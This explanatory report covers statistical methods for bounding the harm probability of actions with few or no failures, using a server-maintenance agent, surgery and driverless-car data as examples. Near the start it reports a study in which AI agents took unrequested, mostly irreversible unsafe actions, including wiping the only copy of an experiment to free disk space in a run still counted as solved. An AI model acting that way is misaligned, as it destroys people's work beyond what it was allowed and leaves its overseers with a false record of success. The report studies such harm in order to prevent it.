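# Inferring the safety of untried actions from small samples of experience

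## What does it mean to infer that an action is safe?

Inferring the safety of an action means judging, from a record of earlier occasions, how likely the action is to do damage when someone takes it again. Doctors face this problem with new drugs, as do computer programs that act on their own and learn from experience. The record is often short, and sometimes there is none. Statistics offers methods for drawing conclusions from such records, and machine learning for using them to choose actions.

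The example used throughout is a maintenance agent, a program that looks after a company's servers by running commands on them. It has run command A 300 times and command B 10 times, with no bad results. It has never run command C. A server now has a fault that any of the three commands might fix. What can the agent reasonably conclude about the danger of each?

Agents of this kind already do damage. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in which AI agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, about one for every 39 runs. This count is rough because language models made the final classification of each case and differed considerably on which actions were unsafe. The tasks required none of these actions, 75% of which were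 irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the run passed its test and was counted as solved.

*Harm* is a bad outcome that either occurs or does not occur when an agent takes an action. The *harm probability* is the true chance, unknown to the agent, that taking the action once in given conditions causes harm. A *trial* is one occasion on which the agent took the action and observed the outcome. In the example, the agent has *zero-failure data* on A and B, meaning that all 300 trials of A and all 10 trials of B were harmless. C is an *untried action*.

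The words "in given conditions" matter because the same action can be harmless on one machine and harmful on another. Clearing the largest directory does no harm where that directory holds temporary files, but 300 harmless runs on such machines are poor evidence about a machine where it holds an experiment. The word "observed" matters because harm can go unnoticed. The lost experiment produced no error message, so an agent that looked only for error messages would have recorded that run as harmless. Rahman and colleagues report that a simple text search misses 77% of the unsafe actions they found.

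### The next run, the next thousand, and how sure

The question "Is command B safe?" combines three others: how likely the next run is to cause harm, how likely at least one of many runs is to cause harm, and how sure the agent is of each answer.

If the harm probability is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harm in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, a thousand runs carry a 63% risk. A command that is fine to run once on request may therefore be too risky to schedule hourly, since it would run a thousand times in six weeks. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) base their theory on the same arithmetic in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They multiply the chances of avoiding disaster at each step, each conditional on no disaster so far, so they don't need to assume independence. They also point out that the agent never observes these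 chances, only whether the disaster happened.

Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, notes that a statement such as "with 95% confidence, *p* is below this bound" involves two risks. The first is *p* itself, the risk in future operation under the same conditions. The second is the 5% risk that the method produced a bound below the true *p*. An analyst can reduce the second risk by asking for more confidence, which requires a higher bound or more trials, but can do little about *p*. Scholz knew of no research on how to balance the two.

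### Chance and ignorance

Someone who watches enough tosses of a coin will learn whether it is fair, but still can't predict the next toss. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) uses this example to distinguish between *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with experiment. For someone who cares about only one toss, the two combine into a single uncertainty about that toss.

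The two cases differ over several tosses. Suppose an agent puts the risk of harm on the next run at 1% for each of two commands. It knows that the first has an independent 1% chance of doing harm on every run. The second is either always harmless or always harmful, and the agent gives the harmful case a probability of 1%. Over a hundred runs, the probability of at least one harmful run is 63% for the first command but still 1% for the second. One harmless trial would show that the second command is always harmless, but the agent would learn nothing about the first from such a trial. The risk of the next run alone therefore leaves out most of what the agent needs for planning.

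Most real cases involve both chance and incomplete knowledge of that chance. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li et al., 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies by chance, but engineers estimate how it varies from limited historical data, so their model of the chance is itself uncertain and improves as data come in. *It's all in your head* (2026) takes a result by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that links chance to belief and applies it to repeated runs of a computer program. If an observer knows only the chance of an outcome, and the order of the runs carries no information, the observer's degree of belief in that outcome on the next run must equal the chance. An observer who does not know the chance has to average over the values it might have.

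*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split is too coarse for machine learning and has caused confusion there. It proposes starting from the decision at hand and asking which part of the uncertainty further data could remove. That question seems more useful for the maintenance agent. Deleting a directory is hardly a random process, since it does harm if the directory holds something irreplaceable. The outcome is uncertain because the agent has not looked inside, and an agent that first checks for a backup faces a different probability of harm from one that does not.

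### Confidence and credence

Frequentist and Bayesian statistics give different kinds of answer to "how sure?", and people regularly read the one as the other.

A frequentist answer describes how often a method errs. One crude method is to run a new command five times and, if nothing goes wrong, declare that its harm probability is below one half. A command that does harm exactly half the time has a 1/32 chance of causing no harm in five runs, and more harmful commands have a smaller chance. The method therefore makes a false declaration at most about 3% of the time, whatever the command. One half is called an *upper bound on harm* at 97% confidence, meaning the largest harm probability that the data do not rule out at that level.

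Once a particular command has passed, the probability that it is dangerous depends partly on the collection it came from. Suppose that collection held 1,000 commands, of which 100 do harm half the time and 900 never do. About 3 of the dangerous commands would pass, along with all 900 harmless ones, so roughly 0.3% of the commands that pass would be dangerous. If the collection had held 900 dangerous commands and 100 harmless ones, about 28 dangerous ones would pass and the figure would be 22%. The method and its error rate are the same in both cases, but the *prior*, the probabilities the agent had reason to hold before the trials, is different. A Bayesian calculation combines the prior with the data into a *posterior*, which gives a credence, or degree of belief, that this command is dangerous.

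Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the mistake of treating a method's success rate as the probability that one particular result is right. They illustrate it with a deliberately silly method for estimating an average from two observations. If the first observation is larger, the method gives an interval containing all the real numbers. Otherwise, it gives an empty interval. The method is right half the time, which makes it a valid 50% confidence procedure, but anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it is right.

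Jerzy Neyman, who laid the foundations of confidence intervals in the 1930s, offered them as a rule of behaviour. Someone who always acts as if the quantity lies in the interval will be right at the stated rate over a long run of cases, even if each case concerns a different quantity. This guarantee needs no prior and is useful to an agent that vets thousands of commands, but it is less useful to an agent about to run command B on one important server. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this objection in 1934, when he asked whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". After a clean record, Bowley said, either something improbable has happened or the quantity is within the limits, and nobody can weigh those two possibilities without judging what was likely beforehand.

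The Bayesian answer also has a drawback, because it requires a justified choice of prior. Even complete ignorance is hard to express as a probability distribution. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) cites Ronald Fisher's remark that not knowing the chances of several outcomes is a different state of knowledge from knowing that they are equal.

### Bandits, decision processes and regret

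An agent also chooses what to do, and its choices determine what it learns. The simplest model of this is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces several machines with unknown payoffs, picks one in each round, and sees what that machine pays. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the player's dilemma as a balance between staying with the option that has paid best so far (exploitation) and trying others that might pay more later (exploration).

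Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use an example in which a player pulls one of two arms each round. The better arm gives a *reward* of 1 with probability 2/3, and the worse arm gives 1 with probability 1/3. *Regret* is how much less reward a player gets than a reference strategy, usually the best one. Over 90 rounds, always pulling the better arm yields 60 on average and alternating yields 45, so the regret of alternating is 15. A player who tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average can do much worse. With probability 1/9, the better arm gives nothing on its first pull and the worse arm gives 1. The player then never returns to the better arm, and the regret grows by an average of 1/3 every round. Some exploration is necessary for good results, and in this game each pull of the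 worse arm loses only 1/3 on average.

The player's actions in a bandit problem don't change the slot machines, but a maintenance agent's commands do change the servers. A *Markov decision process* includes such changes. The world is in some *state*, the agent takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. For the maintenance agent, the state would include what is on the disks and which services are running. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each situation, and regret is now a comparison between whole policies.

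Safety is also a property of policies more than of single actions. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in what they do afterwards. Similarly, deleting yesterday's backup is fine if the policy then writes and checks a new one while the original data are still intact, but reckless if the policy goes on to wipe the original data.

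### Harm that cannot be undone

In the two-armed game, a bad pull loses a third of a point and the next round starts afresh. Much of the theory of learning similarly assumes that decision processes are *ergodic*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Their counterexample is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own from a crash. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists a deleted record, a sent message and a committed payment as the office equivalents. A chatbot's wrong answer, by contrast, stays on the screen, where the user can correct or ignore it.

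*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls irreparable errors *catastrophes*. This report uses the term in the same sense, to mean a harm that nobody can repair or make up for later. Catastrophes need different treatment because the usual standard of success is an average. Learning theorists typically require regret per step to shrink towards zero over time. A single mistake that loses 100 points adds only 0.01 points of regret per step over 10,000 steps, so an agent can make many mistakes while it learns and still meet this standard.

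The same standard fails badly for catastrophes. Suppose an agent grows steadily more careful, so that its risk of catastrophe is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. Its average risk per step goes to zero, but so does its chance of survival, which is 1/(*n* + 1) after *n* steps, or 1% after 99 steps. Some definitions of success hide this problem because they compare the agent with the best policy available from its current state. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent in a trap counts as acting optimally by this measure, since it has no better option.

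The direct way to learn command C's harm probability is to run it, but if C destroys the only copy of something, we learn of the danger only after the damage is done. Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because behaviour it has neglected might always turn out to be the best. So any event the agent keeps having opportunities to cause will, with probability 1, eventually happen. An agent that can destroy itself will therefore either be destroyed or lose the power to destroy itself, which the paper counts as incapacitation. The proof assumes that no course of action earns near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

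A maintenance agent can settle for a much weaker standard than optimality in every computable environment. But it will then leave some commands untried and never learn whether they were harmless, unless it can get evidence about them without running them. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this kind of evidence critical for safety. Their agent's beliefs about different states are correlated, so it can use what it observes in one state to learn about states it has not yet visited.

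## What do harmless trials show about the next one?

If command B did harm half the time, ten harmless runs in a row would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the agent can more or less dismiss that possibility. If B did harm one time in twenty, ten harmless runs would have a 60% chance, so the agent's record is hardly any evidence against that rate. An upper bound on B's harm rate falls between these two rates.

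To find it, recall that *n* independent trials with harm probability *p* are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. For 95% confidence, we look for the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A command more harmful than this bound allows would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. Scholz derives the exact bound from Clopper and Pearson's general 1934 method, which also works when some trials caused harm.

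The bound is 0.99% for command A, with 300 trials, and 25.9% for B, with 10. For C, *n* is zero, and (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 for every *p*, so the data rule out no value of *p* and the bound is 100%.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the exact bound equals 1 − e^(−2.996/*n*). For large *n*, this is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*.

| Harmless trials | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
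| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | undefined |
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The rule is useless for one or two trials and rough for ten, but it is always cautious, because 3/*n* is slightly above the exact bound. Scholz recommends it for about 100 trials or more. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises A's bound to 1.5%.

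None of these figures is a best guess. Scholz considers zero, the obvious guess after *n* harmless trials, too strong a claim because it means that harm will never occur. A common alternative is to pretend that the next trial will do harm and estimate 1/(*n* + 1), which gives 0.33% for A and 9% for B. Scholz calculates that using this estimate as an upper bound gives only about 63% confidence.

### Surgeons with no complications

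James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors in 1983, in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Twelve years later, as keyhole surgery spread rapidly, some surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) replied in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication that hasn't happened yet still can. They offered 3/*n* as the "maximum risk" for series of more than 30 patients. By this rule, a surgeon with 50 operations and no complications can't rule out a complication rate of nearly 6%. "Maximum" is too strong, though, because the true risk can exceed a 95% bound.

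*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and so moves low-risk patients to ordinary wards. After six months, 100 patients have been moved and none has had a cardiac arrest. The upper bound on the risk is then 3%. A hospital would probably not accept cardiac arrests in 3% of its unmonitored patients, so this record is too short to show that the policy is safe, though the true rate may be far lower.

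### How many trials are enough?

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of harmless trials needed for a given bound *p*: *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). A bound of 5% requires 59 trials, 1% requires 299, 0.1% requires 2,995 and 0.01% requires nearly 30,000. Command A has only just reached 1%, and B needs another 289 harmless runs to reach it.

These numbers assume that no trial causes harm. Scholz advises anyone who wants a bound of 0.1% to run 3,000 trials and "hope for the best". Even commands that meet this target often cause harm during that many trials. A command with a true harm probability of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without harm, and one with a probability of 0.01% has a 74% chance. If one harm occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials in all to reach 0.1%.

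Repeated use requires much more evidence of safety. Suppose that A's harm probability is exactly at its bound, so that 300 harmless runs had a 5% chance. The chance that the next 100 runs are all harmless is then the cube root of 0.05, or 37%, so the chance of at least one harm is 63%. Over another 300 runs, it is 95%.

If the agent wants to be 95% confident that the total risk of its future runs is below 5%, it can justify only five more runs of A and none of B. In general, it needs about 58 harmless trials of an action for each further run it wants to justify by this standard.

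The 63% is an upper bound on A's chance of causing harm at this level of confidence, not a forecast, and A may be completely harmless. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later predictions and decisions, and recommends stating a prior instead.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. It asks how many miles driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial and putting this rate into the formula gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had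 driven about 1.3 million miles when the report came out.

More frequent harms take far fewer miles to test. To show that they match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury. For deaths, 275 million miles is the easiest case, because it assumes the cars have no fatal crashes and aims only to show that they match human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human one, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

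Since then, the robotaxi operator Waymo has reached the lowest of these figures, mostly by carrying passengers. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, and the company puts the total through June at 271.3 million. At that pace, the fleet passed 275 million in early July. The total for all driverless fleets is unknown because companies don't have to publish their mileage. Only Waymo does, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a safety institute funded by American car insurers.

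This doesn't mean that Waymo has passed the RAND test. Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths, and explains that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, and the chance of none would have been just over 5%, the usual cutoff for significance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo also considers the national rate the wrong comparison, because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

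The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries and deaths combined. Waymo reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or 55 fewer in all. That means about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck, but it is mostly evidence about serious injuries. To draw conclusions about deaths, we have to assume how the two are related.

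The required mileage also depends on the assessor's prior confidence in the design. For the same claim about deaths, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives 69 million or 476 million miles, depending on that confidence.

### Are the trials really independent, and alike?

Suppose that the 300 runs of command A consist of 30 runs on each of ten servers, and that A always does harm on certain servers and never on others, perhaps because of how they are configured. After the first run on a server, the other 29 add no information. The agent effectively has ten trials, so its bound on the share of servers where A does harm is 26%, the same as for B.

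Miles of driving raise the same difficulty, since a car may cover the same quiet street a thousand times. Zhao and colleagues note that road conditions can make the outcome of one mile depend on another's, but they accept independence as a workable approximation in many practical cases. I expect it to be a poor approximation for a maintenance agent, because the servers it works on are often copies of one another.

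Conditions also change. If someone upgraded the operating system after the 250th run of A, only the last 50 runs took place under present conditions, and they give a bound of 5.8%. Discarding the first 250 runs wastes evidence if the upgrade made no difference to A, but the agent can't tell from the count alone whether it did.

Waymo faces the same choice with its software and mostly pools the miles from all releases, because splitting them up would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the newest release, which Waymo assesses separately before deployment. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a fatal crash during testing could force a redesign that makes the earlier data obsolete.

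Waymo's safety record depends on where its cars drive as much as on their software. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo acknowledges that none of its current cities gets much snow. Even if the record were ten times as long, we could infer little from it about how safely the cars would drive in a blizzard.

### Harm that nobody notices

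If an agent notices only some of the harm it does, a clean record puts a bound only on the rate of harm it notices. To get a bound on the rate of all harm, the agent has to divide that bound by the share of harms it notices. If it relied on a text search as poor as the one Rahman and colleagues describe, it would notice only 23% of harms, and the bound for A would rise from 1% to 4.3%. For B, the result is more than 100%, so ten clean runs would not rule out any rate of harm.

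Some harm also takes time to appear. If command A sometimes corrupts a backup, the agent may find out only when it needs the backup, so it cannot yet count its most recent runs as harmless.

Records of human drivers' crashes are extremely incomplete. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, whereas driverless-car companies must report even fairly minor ones. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) infers that robotaxis are probably even safer than the published comparison suggests. For injury crashes in general, this inference corrects for unreported crashes twice, because Waymo has already raised the human rate to account for them. The inference is stronger for serious injuries, where Waymo made no such adjustment.

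Analysts also have to decide which harms to attribute to the action. Waymo's totals include crashes that other drivers caused. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the company's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault came from a mechanical failure, not the driving software. Whether to count that crash depends on whether the question is about the software or the whole car.

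### May the agent keep checking?

The derivation treated *n* as fixed, as if the agent had decided on 300 trials before it began. Real agents keep checking their records and stop when they have seen enough. In much of statistics, this raises the error rate, because a tester who stops at a favourable moment will find too many favourable results.

Zero-failure data are an exception. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* simulated a tester who examines products from a production line until the first defect, then calculates 3/*n* from the *n* good products before it. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of three defect rates, about 95% of the intervals from 0 to 3/*n* contained the true rate, even though this should be the most misleading place to stop, because the run of good products is at its longest. When the tester stopped halfway to the first defect, more than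 99.7% of the intervals contained the true rate.

The bound can fall below the true harm probability only after enough harmless trials in a row. If the harm probability is 1%, that takes 299 trials, and the chance that the first 299 are all harmless is just under 5%. This chance stays the same even if the agent checks the bound after every trial.

If an agent restarts its count after a harm, the resulting bound can be misleading. Suppose the agent wants a bound below 10%, which takes 29 harmless trials in a row. A command that does harm exactly 10% of the time will eventually pass this test, after an average of about 200 runs, about 20 of them harmful. Restarting the count is justified only if something relevant has changed, such as when someone has fixed the fault.

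An agent that wants to keep the whole record, harms included, and still check it continuously needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds, one after each trial, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is ever wrong. The agent can construct one by imagining a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each trial will be harmless, at odds that would be fair if the harm probability were 1%. If the true harm probability is 1% or more, the gambler has no advantage, and a theorem by Jean Ville limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. So once the gambler has $20, the agent can rule out a harm probability of 1% or more with 95% confidence, however often it has checked the record.

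A gambler who stakes everything on each trial reaches $20 after 299 harmless ones, as in the earlier calculation, but goes broke at the first harm. A gambler who stakes half the money each time needs 595 harmless trials, but a harm takes only half the money, and another 138 harmless trials make up for it. With one harm, this gambler therefore needs 734 trials in total. A tester who fixes the number of trials in advance and allows for one harm needs 473, so the freedom to check at any time requires many more trials here.

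### Testing many commands

Suppose the agent tries 100 commands ten times each, and every command does harm 10% of the time. About 35 of them will do no harm in any of their ten trials, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. These 35 look safer than the other 65 but are just as dangerous. If the agent runs each of the 35 another ten times, about 12 will still have done no harm, and about 4 will still have done none after a third round.

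The upper bound still holds in this case, since it is 26% for each of the 35 commands, well above the true 10%. The mistake is to treat a harmless record as a sign that a command is safer than the others. But the bound can also be wrong when the commands are more dangerous. If all 100 did harm 30% of the time, about three would do no harm in ten trials, and the 26% bound would be too low for each of them. These are also the commands the agent would choose to use. An agent distorts its records in other ways when it decides which commands to keep trying.

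The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% error among the commands. With 100 commands, each gets 0.05%, so the agent solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.0005. The chance that any of the 100 bounds is false is then at most 5%, so the agent may pick any command after seeing the results. Ten harmless trials now give a bound of 53% instead of 26%, and a bound of 1% takes 757 trials instead of 299. The number of trials needed grows slowly with the number of commands. With 10,000 commands, a 1% bound would take 1,215 trials of each.

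In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced a less strict correction that limits the expected share of mistakes among the commands the agent approves. It may suit an agent whose mistakes are easy to repair, but the stricter one seems right to me when a mistake could be catastrophic.

If the agent needs only one command, it can avoid the correction by using the first ten runs of each command to choose a candidate, then judging the candidate only on new runs. A 1% bound requires 299 harmless new runs, however many commands the agent rejected when choosing the candidate.

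## How much does the answer depend on prior beliefs?

If a command that lists files and a command that wipes disks have each run ten times without harm, the formulas so far give both the same upper bound on the harm probability *p*. An engineer would still trust the first command more. A Bayesian calculation can include that judgement in its prior, which here is a distribution over the possible values of *p*. The answer depends more on the prior when the record is shorter.

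Statisticians usually choose the prior from the *Beta* family, whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it carries about as much information as a record of *a* harms in *a* + *b* trials. To update it on *n* harmless trials, the agent multiplies the density by the probability of that record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The product is again a Beta density, with *b* + *n* in place of *b*. The expected harm probability, which is also the probability that the next run does harm, is therefore

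*a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

### Two priors for an agent that knows nothing

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of *p* as equally likely, which is the Beta distribution with *a* = *b* = 1. The probability of harm on the next run is then 1/(*n* + 2), a result known as the *rule of succession*. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of daily sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes day and night, since the rule uses only the number of past sunrises.

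A prior that is uniform over *p* is not uniform over the odds of harm, so Laplace's answer depends on which of the two the analyst makes uniform. In the 1940s, Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives consistent answers whichever scale the analyst uses. For this problem it produces the *Jeffreys prior*, with *a* = *b* = ½, a U-shaped curve highest near 0 and 1.

| Command | Harmless trials | Expected harm, Laplace | Expected harm, Jeffreys | 95% bound, Laplace | 95% bound, Jeffreys |
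| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 300 | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.99% | 0.64% |
| B | 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| C | 0 | 50% | 50% | 95% | 99.4% |

For A and B, the Jeffreys prior roughly halves the expected harm. This prior is U-shaped, with peaks near 0 and 1. Ten harmless runs nearly rule out the peak near 1, and much of the remaining probability lies close to zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that other symmetric priors can lower the estimate further. As *a* and *b* shrink together towards zero, B's 95% bound falls from 23.8% to almost nothing. Analysts use several priors in this range as "noninformative", so that label doesn't determine which one to choose.

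The 50% estimate for C comes entirely from the prior. With no trials, the formula reduces to *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is one half for any symmetric prior. An agent that treated this as a finding would expect half of all untried commands to do harm. The estimate also depends on how the agent sorts outcomes. If it distinguishes harmless runs, minor harm and major harm, and treats every combination of probabilities for the three as equally likely, C's estimated chance of harm becomes two-thirds and B's rises from 8.3% to 15.4%.

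### Putting real knowledge into the prior

Winkler and colleagues prefer to use what people already know. Their main example is a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have had the new one without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's. Laplace's prior and the Jeffreys prior both start with a 50% probability that more than half of patients will react, which no radiologist would believe.

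Suppose instead that a radiologist expects the new risk to equal the old risk of 0.15% and is 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. A Beta distribution with *a* = 0.042 and *b* = 27.96 fits both beliefs. After the 167 patients, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% bound is 0.11%.

These results depend on more than the radiologist's two stated beliefs. If the risk were 0.15%, there would be a 78% chance that none of 167 patients reacted, so the record is weak evidence of a lower risk. Yet the expected risk fell to a seventh of its starting value, because the fitted curve puts a probability of about two-thirds on a risk below one in a million. The radiologist never expressed that belief; it came from the choice of a Beta distribution.

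The paper's warning about cautious bounds comes from a real case. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for, so the chance that she had it depended heavily on the false positive rate. The rule of three gives a rate of at most 3 in 13,000, and using that upper limit puts the chance that Casey was ill below 2%. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior after consulting medical experts and got an expected rate of 1 in 14,000, which raises the chance to 5.3%. Using the seemingly cautious bound therefore reduced the estimated chance of illness by about two-thirds.

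The maintenance agent could make the same mistake. Suppose leaving the server's fault alone carries a 10% risk of losing data. An agent that uses B's frequentist bound of 26% will leave the fault alone, while one that uses Laplace's 8.3% will run B. If 8.3% is a fair estimate, the agent that uses the more cautious bound takes the greater risk.

Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping the whole posterior and calculating from it whatever the decision requires. A decision about a single run requires the mean. For *m* further runs under Laplace's prior, the chance that all are harmless is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so A has a 50% chance of doing harm at least once in its next 300 runs. An agent that treated the mean of 0.33% as A's known rate would put that chance at 63%.

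### Learning a prior from similar commands

An agent that has run many other commands can build a prior from their records. Suppose it has long records for 100 commands that restart services, of which 95 have never done harm and five do harm in about 10% of runs. If C also restarts services, its expected probability of harm is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, instead of 50%. If B also restarts services, its ten harmless runs reduce that probability to 0.18%.

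In *empirical Bayes*, the agent takes the split of 95 to five from the records and treats it as exact. In *hierarchical Bayes*, it also puts a prior on the split, so its uncertainty about the split adds to its uncertainty about C. The difference matters when the agent has records for few commands. If it has records for only three, all harmless, then under empirical Bayes it assigns C zero probability of doing harm. Under hierarchical Bayes, with Laplace's prior on the share of harmful commands, the expected share is one in five. If harmful commands again do harm in 10% of runs, C's expected harm probability is 2%.

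Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, apply this idea to safety software. They treat each program as a random draw from all the programs that a given development process might produce, so long failure-free service by earlier programs counts as evidence about a new one. But they point out that nobody can tell whether an earlier program was free of faults or merely hadn't failed yet. Likewise, the maintenance agent can't tell whether its 95 harmless commands were safe or merely hadn't caused harm yet. It also has to judge whether C belongs with those commands, which no number of trials can settle.

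### Priors of zero

An agent that gives C no chance of doing harm can never learn otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the data. If such an agent ran C and lost a database, it would have to blame something else. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

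Laplace's prior and the Jeffreys prior break the rule in the other direction. Both spread probability over a continuous range, so the single value *p* = 0 has zero probability and the agent can never conclude that a command is completely harmless. After a million harmless runs, Laplace's prior still implies a 50% chance of at least one harmful run in the next million. Yet some commands can't cause certain harms. For example, a command without permission to change the disk can't delete a file.

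A belief that harm is impossible is more useful than a belief that it is rare, because even a small chance of harm per run adds up over many runs. Zhao and colleagues explain that someone who is 99% sure a system has no faults can be at least 99% sure it will survive any number of uses. Evidence for this belief usually comes from the simplicity of the design, which makes it likely that engineers got it right, rather than from trials.

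The same belief makes backups easier to assess. Suppose command A causes harm in 1% of runs, and the agent puts the chance that its snapshot system has any fault at 10%. Zhao and colleagues build on a result by Littlewood and Rushby that allows the agent to multiply these numbers, so the chance that A causes harm and the snapshot fails to undo it is at most 0.1%. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would not be safe, because situations that are difficult for one system are often difficult for the other.

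### Assuming the worst that one's beliefs allow

The radiologist had two beliefs, and the rest of the prior came from the choice of a Beta distribution. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids adding assumptions in this way. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the result from the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim.

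In the simplest case, the agent believes with probability *q* that a command can't do harm, perhaps after reading its code, and has no other opinion about *p*. After *n* harmless trials, it wants to claim that *p* is at most some limit *u*.

If harm is impossible, the clean record had a probability of 1. Otherwise it had a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The remaining prior probability, 1 − *q*, could lie anywhere above zero, and the agent has to find the place that most damages the claim. Any of it between 0 and *u* would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. Above *u*, high values of *p* made the clean record unlikely, so they lose most of their weight once the data come in. The value just above *u* keeps the most, because it gave the record a probability of almost (1 − *u*)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that *p* is at most *u* is therefore at least

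*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *u*)ⁿ)

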